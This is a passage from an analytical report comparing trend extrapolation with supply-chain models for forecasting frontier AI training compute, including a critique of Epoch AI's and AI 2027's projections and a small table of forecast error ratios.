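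A supply model may also give warning of a break in the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies the main weakness of trend extrapolation as its inability to predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and Wang and colleagues list such sudden changes among the usual reasons for combining forecasts. The benefit is still unproven for AI chips. Epoch AI, in 2024, and *AI 2027* both failed to predict how soon wafers would become scarce.

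Whatever happens to chips or budgets, both methods can also be wrong about how much of its compute a developer puts into a single model. Averaging the two forecasts cannot remove this error. When OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, it departed both from the trend and from any supply-chain forecast that assigned a fixed share of OpenAI's chips to its largest run.

### Forecasts that already combine the methods

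*Trends in AI Supercomputers* and two forecasts of how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds already combine trends with supply. The first does this most simply, by checking whether the trend stays within the supply of chips. It extended the growth of the largest computing clusters to two million chips in 2030, then compared this with Epoch AI's projection that factories would make 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips that year. A cluster of that size would need between 1 and 27 percent of them, so the study concluded that the trend could continue. The check provides little evidence about whether anyone would buy the chips.

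*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses a weighted average. Its forecast of model numbers starts from the growth of all AI compute, for which it had two figures: 6.3 times a year, from the past training compute of notable models, and 3.4 times, from AI 2027. It gave the second figure three times the weight of the first because of the detailed analysis behind it:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

The study described this weighting as subjective and also reported forecasts with other weights. The main forecast has a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. The median falls to 64 if the historical rate gets a weight of 10 percent and rises to 101 if it gets 50 percent.

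A bigger problem with the inputs is that the study applied Dean's growth figure of 3.4 to all AI compute, though it describes only the leading company's compute. It includes a factor of 1.5 for that company's rising share of the world's chips. Dean's figure for all AI compute was 2.25, and with that figure the same weights give growth of about 3.3 times a year. Over four years, the difference from the study's result compounds to a factor of about 2.6 in total compute. Forecasters need to check that two forecasts describe the same quantity before averaging them.

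The study also ran its model on the years 2020 to 2023, and its 90 percent intervals included every actual count. But the study had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the result does not show how well the combination predicts new data.

### Epoch AI's chained model of model counts

Epoch AI's projection of model counts, published in May 2025, is a chained model. Epoch AI estimated the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in the biggest cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It started from a cluster of about $3 billion and a run of 100 days. In the median case, the computing speed each dollar buys would rise by 30 percent a year and runs would lengthen by about 13 percent a year. Epoch AI then spread compute across smaller models according to the historical pattern and counted how many models exceeded each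 threshold.

Epoch AI inferred the growth of investment from the growth of training compute, rather than measuring it directly. It divided out the growth due to better hardware and longer training runs, which left investment growing about threefold a year. Multiplying these factors together gives back the original compute trend, so the median scenario is not independent of that trend. It is the same extrapolation with its assumptions made explicit.

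Supply limits can show that an extrapolation's assumptions are too high. Epoch AI first assumed that the largest cluster in 2030 would cost about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the most aggressive one. It then added up the power that all the projected models would need, found the totals unreasonably high, and lowered the assumed costs to $200 billion and $1 trillion. Even after the cut, training would need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, roughly half of the AI power capacity that Epoch AI expected worldwide, and 700 gigawatts in the aggressive one.

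Epoch AI described the median scenario as continuing growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year. The cut seems to have broken that link. Going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years requires growth of only about 2.3 times a year, and

2.3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 3.4

If investment followed that path, the largest training run of 2030 would be about 4.5 times smaller than the stated trend implies. A chained model is useful for exposing mismatches like this one between the budget and the trend.

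Epoch AI tested only part of its model on past data, by extending the average trend in training compute. A two-year extrapolation from 2022 missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of 5 across four thresholds, and an extrapolation from 2019 missed by 8.5. These results support the trend, but the test left out investment, prices and run length, so it can't show whether adding them improved the forecast.

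### Counting each chip from both sides

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* uses wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory production plans to calculate how many units of each of more than 85 chip products could be made. It separately tracks how many units customers receive. Analysts then reconcile the two counts, and SemiAnalysis says that shortages first appear as a gap between them. The forecasts run to 2030 and cover more than 60 buyers.

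Comparing the two counts makes sense because they can expose different mistakes. If packaging bookings imply far more chips than customers receive, an analyst has either overestimated the yield or missed a shortage of another part. Averaging the two counts would hide this discrepancy.

But the description comes from a company selling the model, and it includes no record of the model's past accuracy. The model also covers only the computing power each customer has installed, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much of it will go into one training run. AI 2027 made its largest error in that estimate.

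### A small retrospective comparison

No published study appears to have compared how accurately trend extrapolation and supply-chain models forecast training compute. The closest is the AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027, which covers a single forecast. The survey of 2025 predictions had no question on training compute.

Missing data is one reason nobody can tell which method was more accurate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed models, including all the closed models from 2026 in the sample.

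Forecasts from August 2024 and April 2025 still allow a rough comparison. For training runs, the trend column starts from the largest model known at the time (Gemini Ultra in 2024, Grok 3 in 2025) and applies growth of 4.5 times a year. In the supply column, the 2024 forecast is Epoch AI's calculation of what a developer could do with a quarter of the H100s expected that year, and the 2025 forecast uses Dean's figures for AI 2027. The numbers are error ratios, so 1 means the forecast was exact.

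| Forecast date | Quantity | Outcome | Trend | Supply | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Largest run by July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| April 2025 | Largest run by February 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 | 8 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| April 2025 | Largest run by September 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ – 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6–5.8 | 1.3–5.0 | 1.4–5.4 | 1.3–5.0 |
| April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

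The outcome for September 2026 is the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In the trend column, the world's stock of chips starts at Dean's figure for the end of 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.3 each year.

In every row, either both forecasts were too high, both were too low, or one was almost exact, so the average never beat the better forecast. For training runs, the lower figure was always at least as good as the average, as expected when both forecasts are too high. If both were too low, the higher figure would be the better one. The first row also shows the drawback of averaging a trend with an upper limit, since Epoch AI's figure was for a feasible run.

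Four rows are too few to show whether combining the methods improves the forecast. Three use the same forecast from AI 2027, and two have the same outcome, Grok 4. A secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP before February 2026 would halve all the ratios in the second row. The trend figures were calculated after the fact, although in 2024 Epoch AI had already recommended assuming growth of four to five times a year. The trend for the world's stock uses Dean's starting level and a growth rate that Epoch AI gave in September 2025, five months after his forecast.

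The comparison suggests that correcting a faulty assumption in one forecast is more useful than averaging the two. Dean's forecast of world supply was nearly right, and most of his error came from assigning 40 percent of a company's compute to one model. If he had assigned 5 percent, which is closer to what spending records from 2024 imply, his figure for February 2026 would have been about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an error ratio of 1.0. This correction relies on hindsight, since those records came out after his forecast. But it follows Bates and Granger's advice to remove a known bias before combining forecasts, and it improves the forecast far more than any weighting of the original figures could.

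Forecasters can now make such corrections sooner, because Epoch AI began publishing figures for chip sales and developers' compute in 2026. They can use these figures to check the predicted number of chips and the developer's share of them separately, and adjust whichever was wrong. The portion of the developer's compute that goes into a single training run is still the hardest part to check, because developers have mostly stopped publishing their training-compute figures.
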